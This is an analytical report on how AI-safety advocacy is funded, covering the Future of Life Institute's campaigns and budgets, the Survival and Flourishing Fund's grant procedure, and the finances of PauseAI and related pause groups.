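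The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published in March 2026. It groups its principles under five headings, including keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. FLI counted the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and more than 100 others among the declaration's supporters. Either open letter attracted far more names, but many of the declaration's supporters lead organisations, and a union leader can also bring in the union's members.

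The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, reported in *New Poll* (2026). Pollsters asked them to choose between opposing statements. The most popular principle, with 83% support, was that humanity must remain in control of AI. A ban on companies exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI came second with 77%.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Few people will tell a pollster that humanity should lose control of AI, and respondents can choose the friendlier of two statements without committing to anything. The poll can show that the declaration will offend few voters, but not that anyone will change their vote over it.

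The latest large project on the Future of Life Institute's outreach page is the Pro-Human Assembly 2026, a one-day meeting in Washington that brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates. FLI has not published the meeting's cost. FLI also invites website visitors to sign up for political action alerts, and its general newsletter has grown from about 40,000 subscribers in 2023 to more than 70,000, whom it can reach without paying for advertising each time.

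### Why the message widened

FLI's 2021 programme dealt only with existential risk. The 2023 letter focused on the danger of losing control of AI, but it also included the question of whether machines should take over all the jobs. In 2024 FLI began working on deepfakes. It also joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in an open letter that grouped AI with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, which nearly 4,000 people signed. By 2026 its advertisements were about children, work and love.

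One reason is that most people care more about these subjects than about existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. It found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

A broad coalition also can't require its members to agree on why they want regulation. A union may want it to protect jobs, a church to protect family life, and an AI researcher to prevent extinction, but all three can support a law that makes developers prove their systems are safe. If the researcher demanded that everyone first accept that AI could cause extinction, most of the others would leave. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told the Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon and Beck on the same side as Sanders and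 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

State politics pushes FLI in the same direction. North Carolina's legislature has little power to stop a company in California from training a more capable model, but it could restrict chatbots that befriend children, and members can easily explain a vote for such a bill to parents.

This approach can blur the case for AI safety, because "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A legislature could respond to the advertisements by requiring age checks and warning labels for chatbots, and the companies could comply while still racing to build superintelligence. Parents who joined the campaign to protect their children might then be satisfied and leave. FLI would have spent millions of dollars on a movement that won its demands but didn't reduce the risk FLI exists to address.

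FLI's reputation could also suffer, because officials who have listened to it as a source of expertise on catastrophic risk may start to see it as one more group that dislikes technology. In a statement that Combs quoted, FLI answered that charge by calling its vision "pro-human" and saying that it believes in progress and innovation, but not at the expense of families and communities.

FLI's best answer to the charge of blurring is the declaration itself, which has keeping humans in charge as one of its five headings. People who joined out of concern for children or jobs have therefore also endorsed the point that matters most to AI safety. FLI also still makes the original case on its website, which features an essay by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who wants humanity to "close the gates" on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence before people lose control.

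This answer works for the coalition's leaders, who have read what they signed, but less well for people who have only seen the advertisements. The advertising lines that Combs quotes mention neither extinction nor a pause. FLI is betting that it can attract people with one concern and later get them to act on another. Other movements have managed this, but they usually needed local organisers who stayed in touch with new supporters. FLI's 2025 grants paid for some organising of this kind, with a smaller budget than its advertising.

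### How much goes to outside tactics

A simple way to estimate the share is to count FLI's spending on media and public outreach, plus any grant meant mainly to mobilise people or spread a message. This leaves out research, fellowships, journalism, professional associations, advice to officials and administration.

By that rule, FLI spent about $3.7 million on outside tactics in 2023, or 23% of its total. That was the $3.2 million outreach budget plus the grant to the Center for Humane Technology. In 2024 it spent $2.6 million, or 15%, including the grants to Encode and The Elders.

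The Future of Life Institute's audited accounts show $5.8 million for marketing and communications in 2025. Adding that year's three advocacy grants in the table brings the total to $6.8 million, or 15%. The share would be 22% if all of the roughly $7 million in published grants for the year went to campaigners, except the money for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and the $485,000 listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026).

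FLI's spending on outside tactics therefore more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but its share of the budget hardly changed because FLI was spending more on almost everything. At least before 2026, FLI didn't abandon research and lobbying in favour of campaigns.

These percentages could be well off, mostly for reasons that would make them too low. FLI sorted its costs by purpose in 2023 and 2024, so the outreach budgets for those years should include salaries. For 2025 it published costs by type, with all salaries in one line. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $5.0 million payroll went to people who ran campaigns, or how much of the $2.0 million for "contracts and awards" paid for public messages.

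The policy budget is also hard to classify. FLI probably used it for the deepfakes campaign and some public work on SB 1047, but also used it for work on the EU's AI Act and on weapons treaties. Counting the entire budget as outside tactics would raise the 2024 share from 15% to 46%. That is certainly too high, but the true share could easily be above 20%.

The largest unknown is who received roughly $20 million of FLI's 2025 grants, because FLI has not published the recipients. If all of it went to campaigners, outside tactics would make up about 65% of the year's spending. If FLI gave it to research groups or moved it to sister organisations, the lower estimates would still hold. FLI told applicants that it may also pay grants from its donor-advised funds, so some campaign money might not appear in its spending for the year.

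The share probably rose in 2026. FLI could spend up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, which is more than it spent on all marketing in 2025 and equal to 17% of that year's budget. That amount doesn't include assemblies, organisers or communications staff. FLI's auditors signed off the 2025 accounts in June 2026, so full figures for 2026 should be available in mid-2027 if the next audit follows the same schedule.

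## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose, and how much goes to public campaigns?

Unlike FLI's directors, who decide for themselves how to spend FLI's money, Jaan Tallinn mostly asks other people how to spend his. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits these advisers, runs their discussions and turns their opinions into recommended grants, which Tallinn then pays. According to a copy of SFF's home page kept by Longterm Wiki, it has organised about $152 million in gifts and grants since 2019. That includes $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, more than FLI gave away in any of those years.

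SFF's published tables show a fair amount of money for public campaigning and almost none for protest. People often assume that SFF backs protest. That is a reasonable assumption because SFF designed its procedure to favour projects that one evaluator loves, even if the others don't, and a protest group is often that sort of project.

### Getting into the round

An applicant first has to persuade a speculator, one of about 40 people who can approve quick early grants from Tallinn's money. Their budgets totaled about $20 million in February 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. The speculators include Oliver Habryka, who helped design the system, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI began as a research group and now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful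 AI.

A speculator can approve a speculation grant within a week, and the grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main round, where the larger sums are. Applicants without one almost never reach the main round, because an evaluator has to add them by hand. In its 2026 call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only the applications that were evaluated, so the share of all applicants who receive a grant may be much lower.

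SFF subtracts the early money from the amount the main round recommends. If a group has already received $50,000 and the main round recommends $200,000, the group gets another $150,000. If the main round recommends less than $50,000, the group keeps the early money and gets no more.

The evaluators' judgments in the main round also determine how much each speculator can give away in future. In SFF's example, a speculator named Alice starts with a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. The evaluators later judge that her grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had done as much good as the best dollar in the round. Tallinn has decided to return three times that amount to the speculator's budget, so Alice gets back $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If the evaluators had judged the grant worthless, she would have had $150,000 left.

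Alice never owns this money, but her influence over it depends on how well she predicts the evaluators' opinions. SFF says she is free to back projects the evaluators are unlikely to value. A speculator could fund a protest group that she liked and they did not once or twice, but her budget would shrink each time.

### From opinions to dollar amounts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve evaluators, which it calls recommenders, in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six served on the Main Track. Three served on the Freedom Track, which focuses on ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which focuses on ways AI could empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag their applications for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, but every recommender may fund any eligible applicant.

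For each applicant, a recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar would be, how much money the applicant could use before another dollar did no good, and how quickly the value falls in between. These estimates define a marginal utility function, a curve showing the value of each additional dollar given what the applicant already has. The recommenders then meet, argue and revise their curves.

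Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. Recommenders whose judgement he trusts more therefore direct more of his money.

The software then simulates the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, one recommender gives a small amount, such as $1,000, to the applicant whose next dollar they value most. As an applicant's total rises, its next dollar becomes less valuable on every recommender's curve, even if that recommender has given it nothing.

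In an invented example, a safety laboratory and a group that organises marches have applied. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each score the value of the first dollar to each applicant from 0 to 10. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the applicant has all the money it can use.

| Applicant | Ana's score for the first dollar | Ben's score for the first dollar | Money it can use |
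|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 4 | $200,000 |
| March organisers | 0 | 10 | $100,000 |

The funder trusts Ana and Ben equally and lets each direct $50,000. Ana gives all of hers to the laboratory because she sees no value in marches. Ben starts with the march organisers. His score for their next dollar falls from 10 to 5 as he gives them his $50,000, but it stays above his score for the laboratory, which Ana's money has lowered from 4 to 3. So Ben never switches, and each applicant receives $50,000.

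The march organisers got $50,000 because Ben didn't need Ana's consent. A committee that required both votes would have given them nothing. If the software had averaged the two sets of scores and spent the whole $100,000 accordingly, they would have received about $18,000.

However, Ben did need the funder to trust him with the money. If the funder had let Ana direct $90,000 and Ben only $10,000, the march organisers would have received $10,000, with no change in either recommender's scores.

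SFF has also added a simulated recommender that uses the average of the recommenders' curves. In 2025 this "Synthetic Mean Recommender" directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. This gave some extra money to applicants that many recommenders liked moderately. Tallinn, who has also invested in AI companies, can adjust the amounts before they become final and may fund applicants that the process did not recommend.

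### Did one enthusiast win MIRI's grant?

SFF acknowledges that its system favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". The clearest evidence is a grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. At least two recommenders publicly disowned the grant in 2025, as SFF allows, but the company was still set to receive $667,000.

MIRI's funding in the same round also seems to have depended on a few people. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 and the Main Track recommended $46,000. MIRI got nothing from the Fairness Track or the simulated average. At most three people, including the AI ethicist Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, were therefore responsible for 97% of MIRI's money.

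But the split doesn't prove that the other recommenders would have refused MIRI. Two of the six people on the Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and would normally have had to stay out of the decision. The other four may have liked MIRI but thought more money would do little good once the Freedom Track had brought MIRI's total to about $1.6 million. None of the twelve publicly disowned the grant.

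The track labels can also be misleading. SFF expected the Freedom Track's recommenders to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, 41% of the round. Tallinn presumably gave their judgement more weight, since his curves and final adjustments decide how much each person directs. A project may therefore have received money through that track as much because he trusted its three recommenders as because the project had any connection with freedom.

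MIRI would receive most of this money only if other donors gave too. It already had $215,000 as a speculation grant. The remaining $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, a promise to add to outside donations at a set rate, up to that amount. MIRI had chosen a one-to-one rate and a deadline of 31 December 2025, so it needed to raise $1,392,000 from other donors by then to collect the full pledge.

SFF introduced these matching pledges in 2025. Applicants choose how much Tallinn will give for each dollar they raise elsewhere, from $0.25 to $4, and the software improves their evaluations to reflect the outside money they must raise. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, chose the lowest rate, so it needed nearly $2.8 million from other donors to collect $696,000 from Tallinn. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) called the pledges an experiment to help applicants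 raise money more widely, because competition for SFF's money had become fierce.

Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations. They suit organisations that already have loyal donors, but are worth much less than cash to a young protest group because they depend on finding other donors.

### Classifying the $34.33 million

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025. A broad count of campaigning includes every organisation known mainly for building public or political support for limits on AI, and counts everything SFF recommended for it. Five organisations fit this rule:

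| Organisation | What it does | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Commissions polls on AI and promotes the results | $1,635,000 |
| MIRI | Campaigns for a halt, and does some research | $1,607,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbies for AI safety laws | $772,000 |
| Encode | Organises young people and promotes AI laws | $516,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | Warns the public about harm from technology | $468,000 |

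Recommendations to campaign groups come to about $5.0 million, or 15% of the total. The AI Policy Institute and MIRI had the second and third largest recommendations in the round, after the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI.

Excluding all matching pledges, which may never have paid out in full, leaves the share at 15%. The choice of rule affects the share far more, as the next table shows by applying several rules to the same recommendations.

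| What counts as an outside tactic | Amount | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to PauseAI or PauseAI US | $0 | 0% |
| Groups that mainly organise their own supporters (Encode) | $0.5 million | 2% |
| The same, plus groups that mainly address the public (MIRI and the Center for Humane Technology) | $2.6 million | 8% |
| The same, plus the AI Policy Institute | $4.2 million | 12% |
| The broad count, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $5.0 million | 15% |
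| The broad count, plus groups that inform the public | $9.9 million | 29% |

The last row adds five organisations: the AI Futures Project; the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism; AI Lab Watch, which assesses AI companies' safety practices; and Palisade Research and CivAI, which demonstrate what dangerous AI systems can do. All five may increase public concern, but none exists mainly to tell people what to demand. If they counted as campaigners, almost any well-publicised research would count as an outside tactic.

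The 12% row is the most useful because it comes closest to the rule applied to FLI. SFF's share is slightly smaller than the 15% or more that FLI spent on outside tactics in 2025, and its $4.2 million is less than FLI's $6.8 million.

Even the 12% figure depends on some doubtful choices. The AI Policy Institute's polls may influence the public through the press, but they are also meant for lawmakers, so its work could be called an inside tactic. All five grants are for general support, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money paid for campaigns. MIRI, for instance, still employs researchers. The rule also leaves out the $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which promotes state laws on AI safety. Adding it would raise the broad count to 16%.

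The amount also depends on who is evaluating. Freedom Track recommenders supplied nearly $3.0 million of the $5.0 million in the broad count. The Main Track, which had twice as many recommenders, supplied $1.8 million, and the Fairness Track nothing. SFF changes its recommenders each round, so campaigners could receive much less in another year even if SFF's stated priorities stay the same.

### What earlier rounds funded

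Campaigners received much less in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million in recommendations from the main round, including $1.87 million, or 10%, for the same five organisations. It also lists $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for strict regulation, and $31,000 for the Midas Project, a watchdog that pressures AI companies. Including these two groups brings the campaigners' total to about $2.2 million, or 11%.

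Most of that was for lobbying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund alone received $1,621,000. The AI Policy Institute got $142,000, MIRI $54,000 and Encode $50,000. The Center for Humane Technology doesn't appear. Excluding lobbying groups, the share for 2024 falls to a little over 1%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published a combined table for the second half of 2023. It covers SFF's own round and Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also financed. The combined recommendations come out like this:

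| Round | Total recommended | Public campaigners | Public campaigners and lobbying groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed | $18.8 million | $0.4 million (2%) | $0.8 million (4%) |
| 2024 main round | $19.0 million | $0.3 million (1%) | $2.2 million (11%) |
| 2025 main round | $34.3 million | $4.2 million (12%) | $5.0 million (15%) |

The 2023 row covers only the second half of the year and omits $21 million that went out in the first half, so the table alone isn't enough to establish a trend. But from 2024 to 2025, MIRI's recommendation rose thirtyfold, and the AI Policy Institute's and Encode's each rose more than tenfold.

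A change of evaluators can't fully explain this, because Watson and Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in both years. The track's recommendations grew from $3.29 million to $13.99 million, so the same two people, each with one or more colleagues, had much more money to direct. MIRI may also have asked for more in 2025.

The jump is also smaller than the main rounds suggest, because SFF made many of its 2024 grants outside them. Its Initiative Committee, in which Tallinn and SFF's advisers discuss ideas with a few anonymous voters, makes grants without waiting for applications. SFF's published list shows about $16.6 million in grants from the committee that year, including $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute, and $1.2 million to an AI safety project at HITRECORD, the film and television producer that FLI has also supported.

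Adding these grants, and another $4.1 million that SFF recommended for work on controllable computer chips, brings the 2024 total to about $40.6 million. Public campaigners, including HITRECORD, received about $1.8 million of that, or 4%. Their share may therefore have tripled between 2024 and 2025, rather than grown tenfold.

### What the pause organisers received

The only grants to pause organisers in any of these rounds appear in the 2023 table, and all came through Lightspeed. Holly Elmore's "AI Moratorium Movement" received $88,900, a moratorium project under the name Colbourn received $30,000, and PauseAI received $20,000. Together they received $138,900, or 1.4% of the $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended.

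Still, the money came when it was most useful, because Elmore was working alone in 2023 and $88,900 was far more than any of the individual gifts she had started with. Lightspeed was also quick, and its announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*, offered an even faster route for applicants who couldn't wait 60 days, funded from the budgets of SFF's speculators.

It also supported people who had not yet built an organisation. Many of its entries in the table consist of a surname and a project. Under its current rules, by contrast, SFF can fund an individual only if a charity has agreed to receive the money on their behalf. New movements usually begin with individuals, so this rule alone would have excluded some early organisers.

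Whether these grants make SFF a funder of pause groups depends on whether they count as SFF's. Tallinn paid for them, and SFF published them at his request. But Lightspeed had a different group of recommenders, who made their decisions before SFF made its own. SFF doesn't seem to count the grants as its own either. Its two announcements for 2023 add up to about $42 million, but its home page shows $33 million for the year. Lightspeed's $9.6 million would explain the gap almost exactly.

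PauseAI US reportedly won several SFF speculation grants but then received nothing in the 2024 main round. The published table confirms only the lack of a main-round grant. It lists neither PauseAI US nor any project of that name at Manifund, then the group's fiscal sponsor. In its appeal late that year, PauseAI US told donors that it had received less funding than it expected and would run out of money at the end of 2024, but it did not mention SFF.

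SFF's tables don't show whether the speculation grants existed, because they appear to leave out applicants that the main round turned down. SFF reported that in 2024 speculation grants exceeded the main round's recommendations by $0.85 million. Seven organisations in the table account for all of that, and each also got something from the main round. The figure therefore leaves out any applicant that won a speculation grant and then got nothing from the main round, and a round with so many applicants very probably had some. The 2025 figures follow the same pattern, so either pause group could have received a small speculation grant that year without appearing in the table.

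If PauseAI US did win several speculation grants, its case shows a limit of a system designed around enthusiasts. Several speculators must have thought the group worth funding, but speculators have no say in the main round unless they are also recommenders. In that round, at least one of twelve recommenders had to think an extra dollar would do more good at PauseAI US than at dozens of other applicants, many of which couldn't turn to Good Ventures either. Benjamin Todd, one of the twelve, drew on this round for his estimate that groups without access to Good Ventures face a higher funding bar.

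The main round may also have turned the group down for reasons unrelated to protest. Recommenders could have doubted its management or thought it already had enough money. SFF doesn't publish their reasons or name unsuccessful applicants. The records don't show whether PauseAI or PauseAI US applied in 2025.

A larger budget would probably not have brought PauseAI US a grant in 2025. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated what its recommenders would have done with another $5 million or $15 million. PauseAI US, which by then had its own charitable status, is not among the charities that would have received money. With the larger sum, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received another $840,000, the Center for Humane Technology $440,000, Encode $170,000 and MIRI $160,000. The recommenders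 would still have favoured these established campaigners, which together would have received about 11% of the extra money.

### The missing results for 2026

SFF planned to announce the results of its 2026 main round in September, but had apparently not published them by 7 October. It expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds that year, including $10–20 million through the Main Track and $2–4 million through each of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks.

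If SFF keeps to those plans, campaigners may do worse than in 2025, because they relied heavily on the Freedom Track. But that track had the same planned budget in 2025 and directed more than three times the planned maximum. SFF has also added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. These rounds may make little difference to campaigners, since each has its own recommenders and an expected budget of $2–4 million.

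Dustin Moskovitz's arrival as a second funder is harder to assess. Each funder in an S-process round draws separate curves for the recommenders, so Moskovitz could support the cautious ones while Tallinn supported the others. When FLI was a second funder in late 2023, its $1.5 million went to three policy groups and a research group, and none went to campaigners. Campaigners could gain without receiving any of Moskovitz's money if he funds more of the research that Tallinn would otherwise have funded.

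### Is SFF a funder of outside tactics?

SFF has been a substantial funder of public campaigning since at least 2025, but its funding of protest is negligible. The $138,900 that Tallinn gave to pause organisers through Lightspeed is less than a thousandth of the funding SFF has organised since 2019, and SFF's own rounds in 2024 and 2025 list no grants to them. Tallinn may have given more elsewhere. He counted $51 million in grants from his donations in 2024, about $10 million more than SFF's total for the year, though timing could explain some of the difference.

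SFF's recommenders evidently don't object to the demand for a pause, since the third-largest recommendation, more than $1.6 million, went to MIRI, which wants AI development to stop. MIRI makes its case in books, articles and briefings, and many people in the field have known its leaders for years. PauseAI US makes a similar demand by protesting with a megaphone outside company offices. The records don't show whether the recommenders preferred MIRI's methods, its reputation or its people.

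## Who pays for the pause groups?

Most of the pause groups' money with a known source came from FLI and one large individual donor, Greg Colbourn. Small donors also helped to start the groups. SFF recommended nothing for them in its main rounds in 2024 or 2025.

### Four groups with similar names

PauseAI, also called PauseAI Global, is the international group. Joep Meindertsma started it in May 2023 on the chat platform Discord, while also running a company. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, it became a Dutch foundation in February 2024 and has a tax status that makes gifts deductible in the Netherlands. Meindertsma chairs its unpaid board. Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years, is now chief executive and leads a small paid team that formed after a change of leadership in December 2025.

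PauseAI has national groups in more than fifteen countries. They hold lawful protests, write to politicians and recruit volunteers. PauseAI gives them a charter, shared tools and some money, and it can take back their right to use the name.

Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is not one of these chapters. It has a staff of three, including Felix De Simone, who lobbies in Washington and helps voters contact their representatives.

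PauseAI UK is a PauseAI chapter that is becoming independent. Its director, Joseph Miller, is also doing a PhD at Oxford, and PauseAI UK says he has organised for the group since its first protest in May 2023. In February 2026 the chapter helped organise a march of about 300 people to the London offices of AI companies. PauseAI calls the march the largest AI safety protest so far.

| Group | Legal form | Leader | Main tactics | Yearly cost |
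|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Dutch foundation | Maxime Fournes | Protests and email campaigns through national groups | At least $300,000 |
| PauseAI US | US charity, a 501(c)(3) | Holly Elmore | Protests and constituent lobbying | $440,000 |
| PauseAI UK | Chapter becoming a separate legal entity | Joseph Miller | Protests and open letters | About £100,000 |

Stop AI, which blockades OpenAI's offices, is outside this network. Its legal form, budget and donors are unclear. A blockade needs very little money because it depends on people willing to risk arrest, and legal fees may exceed the cost of the protest itself.

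The similar names can confuse donors as well as journalists. In late 2024 Michael Dickens, a donor with a limited budget, asked on Manifund whether he should give to PauseAI or PauseAI US. He would have preferred a single organisation that could spend the money wherever it was most needed.

Elmore recommended her own group, while admitting she was biased. She wrote that Meindertsma's organisation had no full-time employees at the time. He wanted to pay volunteers small stipends, while she wanted to hire staff to coordinate volunteers. She also argued that most of the AI companies and the most important government were in the United States. PauseAI has since moved towards her model by hiring staff, which makes it more expensive to run.

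### One institution gave most of PauseAI's money

According to a second-hand summary of PauseAI's funding page, the group has received about €715,000 since 2023. FLI gave €422,961 of that (59%) in 2025. At summer 2025 exchange rates, the grant was worth almost exactly $500,000, the top of the usual range in FLI's call for projects to organise the public.

It is possible to identify some of the rest. Colbourn gave PauseAI US a bitcoin worth about $90,000 in late 2024 and said he intended to give PauseAI a similar amount. Colbourn later reported giving $180,000 to the two groups together, so PauseAI's half was probably about €85,000. Lightspeed Grants recommended another $20,000 in 2023. If the €715,000 includes both, PauseAI's income looks like this:

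| Source | Approximate amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | €423,000 | 59% |
| Greg Colbourn | €85,000 | 12% |
| Lightspeed Grants | €18,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | €189,000 | 26% |

Small donors therefore supplied at most about a quarter of the money. Their share may be lower, because "everyone else" could include other large donors.

PauseAI's account of its finances seems to contradict these numbers. In mid-2026 it said it had done all its work since 2023 on less than $600,000, but €715,000 is roughly $800,000, a difference too large for exchange rates to explain.

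The $600,000 is most likely what PauseAI had spent, and the $800,000 what it had received. Colbourn's gift and the grants from FLI and Lightspeed total about $610,000, so total income could not have been under $600,000 unless FLI had held back part of its grant. PauseAI also still had money when it made the statement, since it expected to last another four months.

If this explanation is right, PauseAI had at least $200,000 left and was planning to spend about $50,000 a month, twice the monthly cost of the bare survival budget it described at the time. It may well have been spending that much, because it had recently hired an executive team and several national organisers. But the summary could also include money that FLI had promised but not yet paid.

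PauseAI's first accounts should show who funds it. They cover an unusually long period, from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and the foundation promised an annual report within six months of the period's end. People who donated during that period had no full annual report to consult.

FLI's grant allowed PauseAI, a volunteer network, to hire staff. In September 2025, PauseAI announced the grant and advertised four paid positions: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. FLI's money probably reached PauseAI UK through PauseAI, which paid all of the chapter's staff costs. Because local people ran the chapter, its supporters might not have guessed that its main backer was an American institute.

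Some of PauseAI's resources don't appear in its income. PauseAI lists among its achievements a Google Ads grant worth $10,000 a month, presumably from Google's programme of free advertising for charities. If PauseAI used the whole allowance, it would get $120,000 of advertising a year. Google is also the parent company of Google DeepMind, whose London office PauseAI members have picketed.

Unpaid work is probably worth even more. Before he became chief executive, Fournes worked full time for two years without pay, mostly building the French chapter. In late 2024, PauseAI US budgeted about $87,000 a year for each staff member. At that rate, his two years were worth about $173,000, nearly as much as Colbourn's gifts to both groups.

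### A bitcoin and eleven smaller gifts

PauseAI US comes closer to the popular picture of a group funded by small donors. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore wrote that her first supporters were donors from Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Their gifts, of up to about $10,000 each, let her leave her job and organise full time. But even then, her grant from Lightspeed was about nine times as large as the biggest of these gifts.

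PauseAI US ran short of money in late 2024 and asked for $150,000 to operate until the middle of 2025. It put its annual costs at $260,000 for salaries, about $24,000 for running the office and $7,500–15,000 for events. Three people's salaries made up nearly nine tenths of the budget, so the group could not save much by holding fewer protests.

The appeal raised exactly $100,000 from twelve donations, all of which appear in PauseAI US's transaction list on Manifund. Colbourn's bitcoin brought in $90,000. The next largest gift was $5,000, and the other ten ranged from $50 to $1,500. Assuming nobody gave twice, eleven people or households contributed the remaining tenth.

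Colbourn founded a hotel in 2018 where people could live while working on projects to do good, and has since turned to stopping the development of superintelligence. He urged others with a net worth of seven figures or more to give similar amounts, writing that there was "no point being rich when the world ends".

Colbourn could give more because he donated the bitcoin itself. If he had sold it first, he would have owed British capital gains tax, at a top rate of 24%. If almost all of the bitcoin's value was profit, he would have had £76 left from every £100. The charity instead received the full £100, which is 32% more and matches the figure he cited. Few people who give $100 get this advantage, because they rarely own an asset that has risen so much.

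Some readers of Colbourn's announcement thought gifts like his had become unusual among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. One suggested that people had stopped making six-figure gifts because they looked trivial next to Open Philanthropy's budget. That reader considered this a mistake, because a gift does the same amount of good however much a billionaire gives. The mistake would be worse in the case of a pause group, since Open Philanthropy wasn't offering it any money.

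That same season, Elmore told voters in an online donation contest that PauseAI US had "no big funders". This was fair if she meant foundations that gave every year, but one man gave the group more than three months of its budget shortly before or after she said it.

The Future of Life Institute then became a big funder of PauseAI US. It lists $200,000 for the group, or 45% of the $440,000 budget that Elmore projected for 2026. She described that budget as in line with the year before, so the group's budget had grown well beyond the roughly $295,000 a year it planned in late 2024, though it still had three staff.

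Elmore wanted to raise $1 million in 2026 to build up a reserve and hire more people. The eleven smaller donors in the 2024 appeal gave an average of $909. To reach her goal, she would need 1,100 donors like them or eleven more who each gave as much as Colbourn, though there may not be that many donors of his size.

### How individuals can give

Manifund made the 2024 appeal unusually transparent. Each project has a public page where people can see the budget, question the organisers and track donations. If a project has a minimum goal and doesn't reach it, Manifund returns the money, so small donors don't pay for part of a plan that never goes ahead.

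PauseAI US paid a 5% fee on donations to Manifund, its fiscal sponsor at the time. The fee on $100,000 is $5,000, half the total the smaller donors gave. PauseAI US no longer needed a sponsor once it had its own charitable status. It now says it has stopped working with Manifund altogether because Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

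PauseAI US has collected donations through every.org and Zeffy, a platform that charges charities no fees. In one appeal on every.org, it asked for $10,000 to pay for two years of software that helps supporters call their representatives, and offered to name a business or individual who sponsored the whole purchase. A specific appeal shows someone who gives $50 what the money will help buy, but it's harder to raise money this way for insurance or bookkeeping.

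PauseAI accepts bank transfers, PayPal payments and orders from a merchandise shop. Supporters can also set up regular PayPal donations, which help the group estimate next month's income. Shop payments by American card carry a fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which takes about 9% of a $5 payment but only 3% of a $500 one.

Small gifts are well suited to funding volunteer stipends. In a December campaign, PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 for stipends of €175 a month, enough to support ten people throughout 2026. The stipends don't replace a salary, but PauseAI says they let someone who could otherwise spare only a few hours at weekends lead a chapter. The campaign also relied on richer supporters, who promised to match donations until Christmas.

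PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and PauseAI calls it the first chapter that can support itself. Membership fees are more reliable than occasional appeals because members expect to pay again next year. But a hundred members can't cover a full salary unless each pays hundreds of euros, so the chapter must also have other income.

### The donation election

The Effective Altruism Forum, a website where effective altruists discuss causes and charities, runs an annual donation election. Users give to a shared fund and vote on candidate charities, and the organisers divide the fund among the three winners. PauseAI US entered in 2024 and came close to winning.

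Voters ranked as many charities as they liked. The organisers then removed the charity with the fewest first-choice votes and passed each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. They repeated this until three charities remained. Under this system, a charity needs some voters to rank it first and many others to find it an acceptable second or third choice.

PauseAI US did well on first choices, as the *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) show:

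| Charity | Ballots that ranked it | First choices | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 249 | 32 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 251 | 60 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 260 | 36 | $7,844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 187 | 44 | None |
| PauseAI US | 166 | 43 | None |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 192 | 24 | None |

Of the 485 voters, 43 made PauseAI US their first choice, more than chose Rethink Priorities or the Shrimp Welfare Project. But those two charities gained more support as others dropped out. When the organisers removed the Against Malaria Foundation, for example, 27 of its ballots went to Rethink Priorities.

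PauseAI US also had determined opponents. Of the 44 people who ranked every charity, ten ranked it last, twice as many as ranked any other candidate last. The sample is small, and people who rank dozens of charities may not be typical. Still, the result fits the split among commenters, some of whom called PauseAI US pivotal and others harmful.

The election rewarded broad approval, while SFF's procedure favours projects with one keen backer, so SFF's should have suited PauseAI US better. The group won nothing from either in 2024, so the choice of procedure can't fully explain why it went unfunded.

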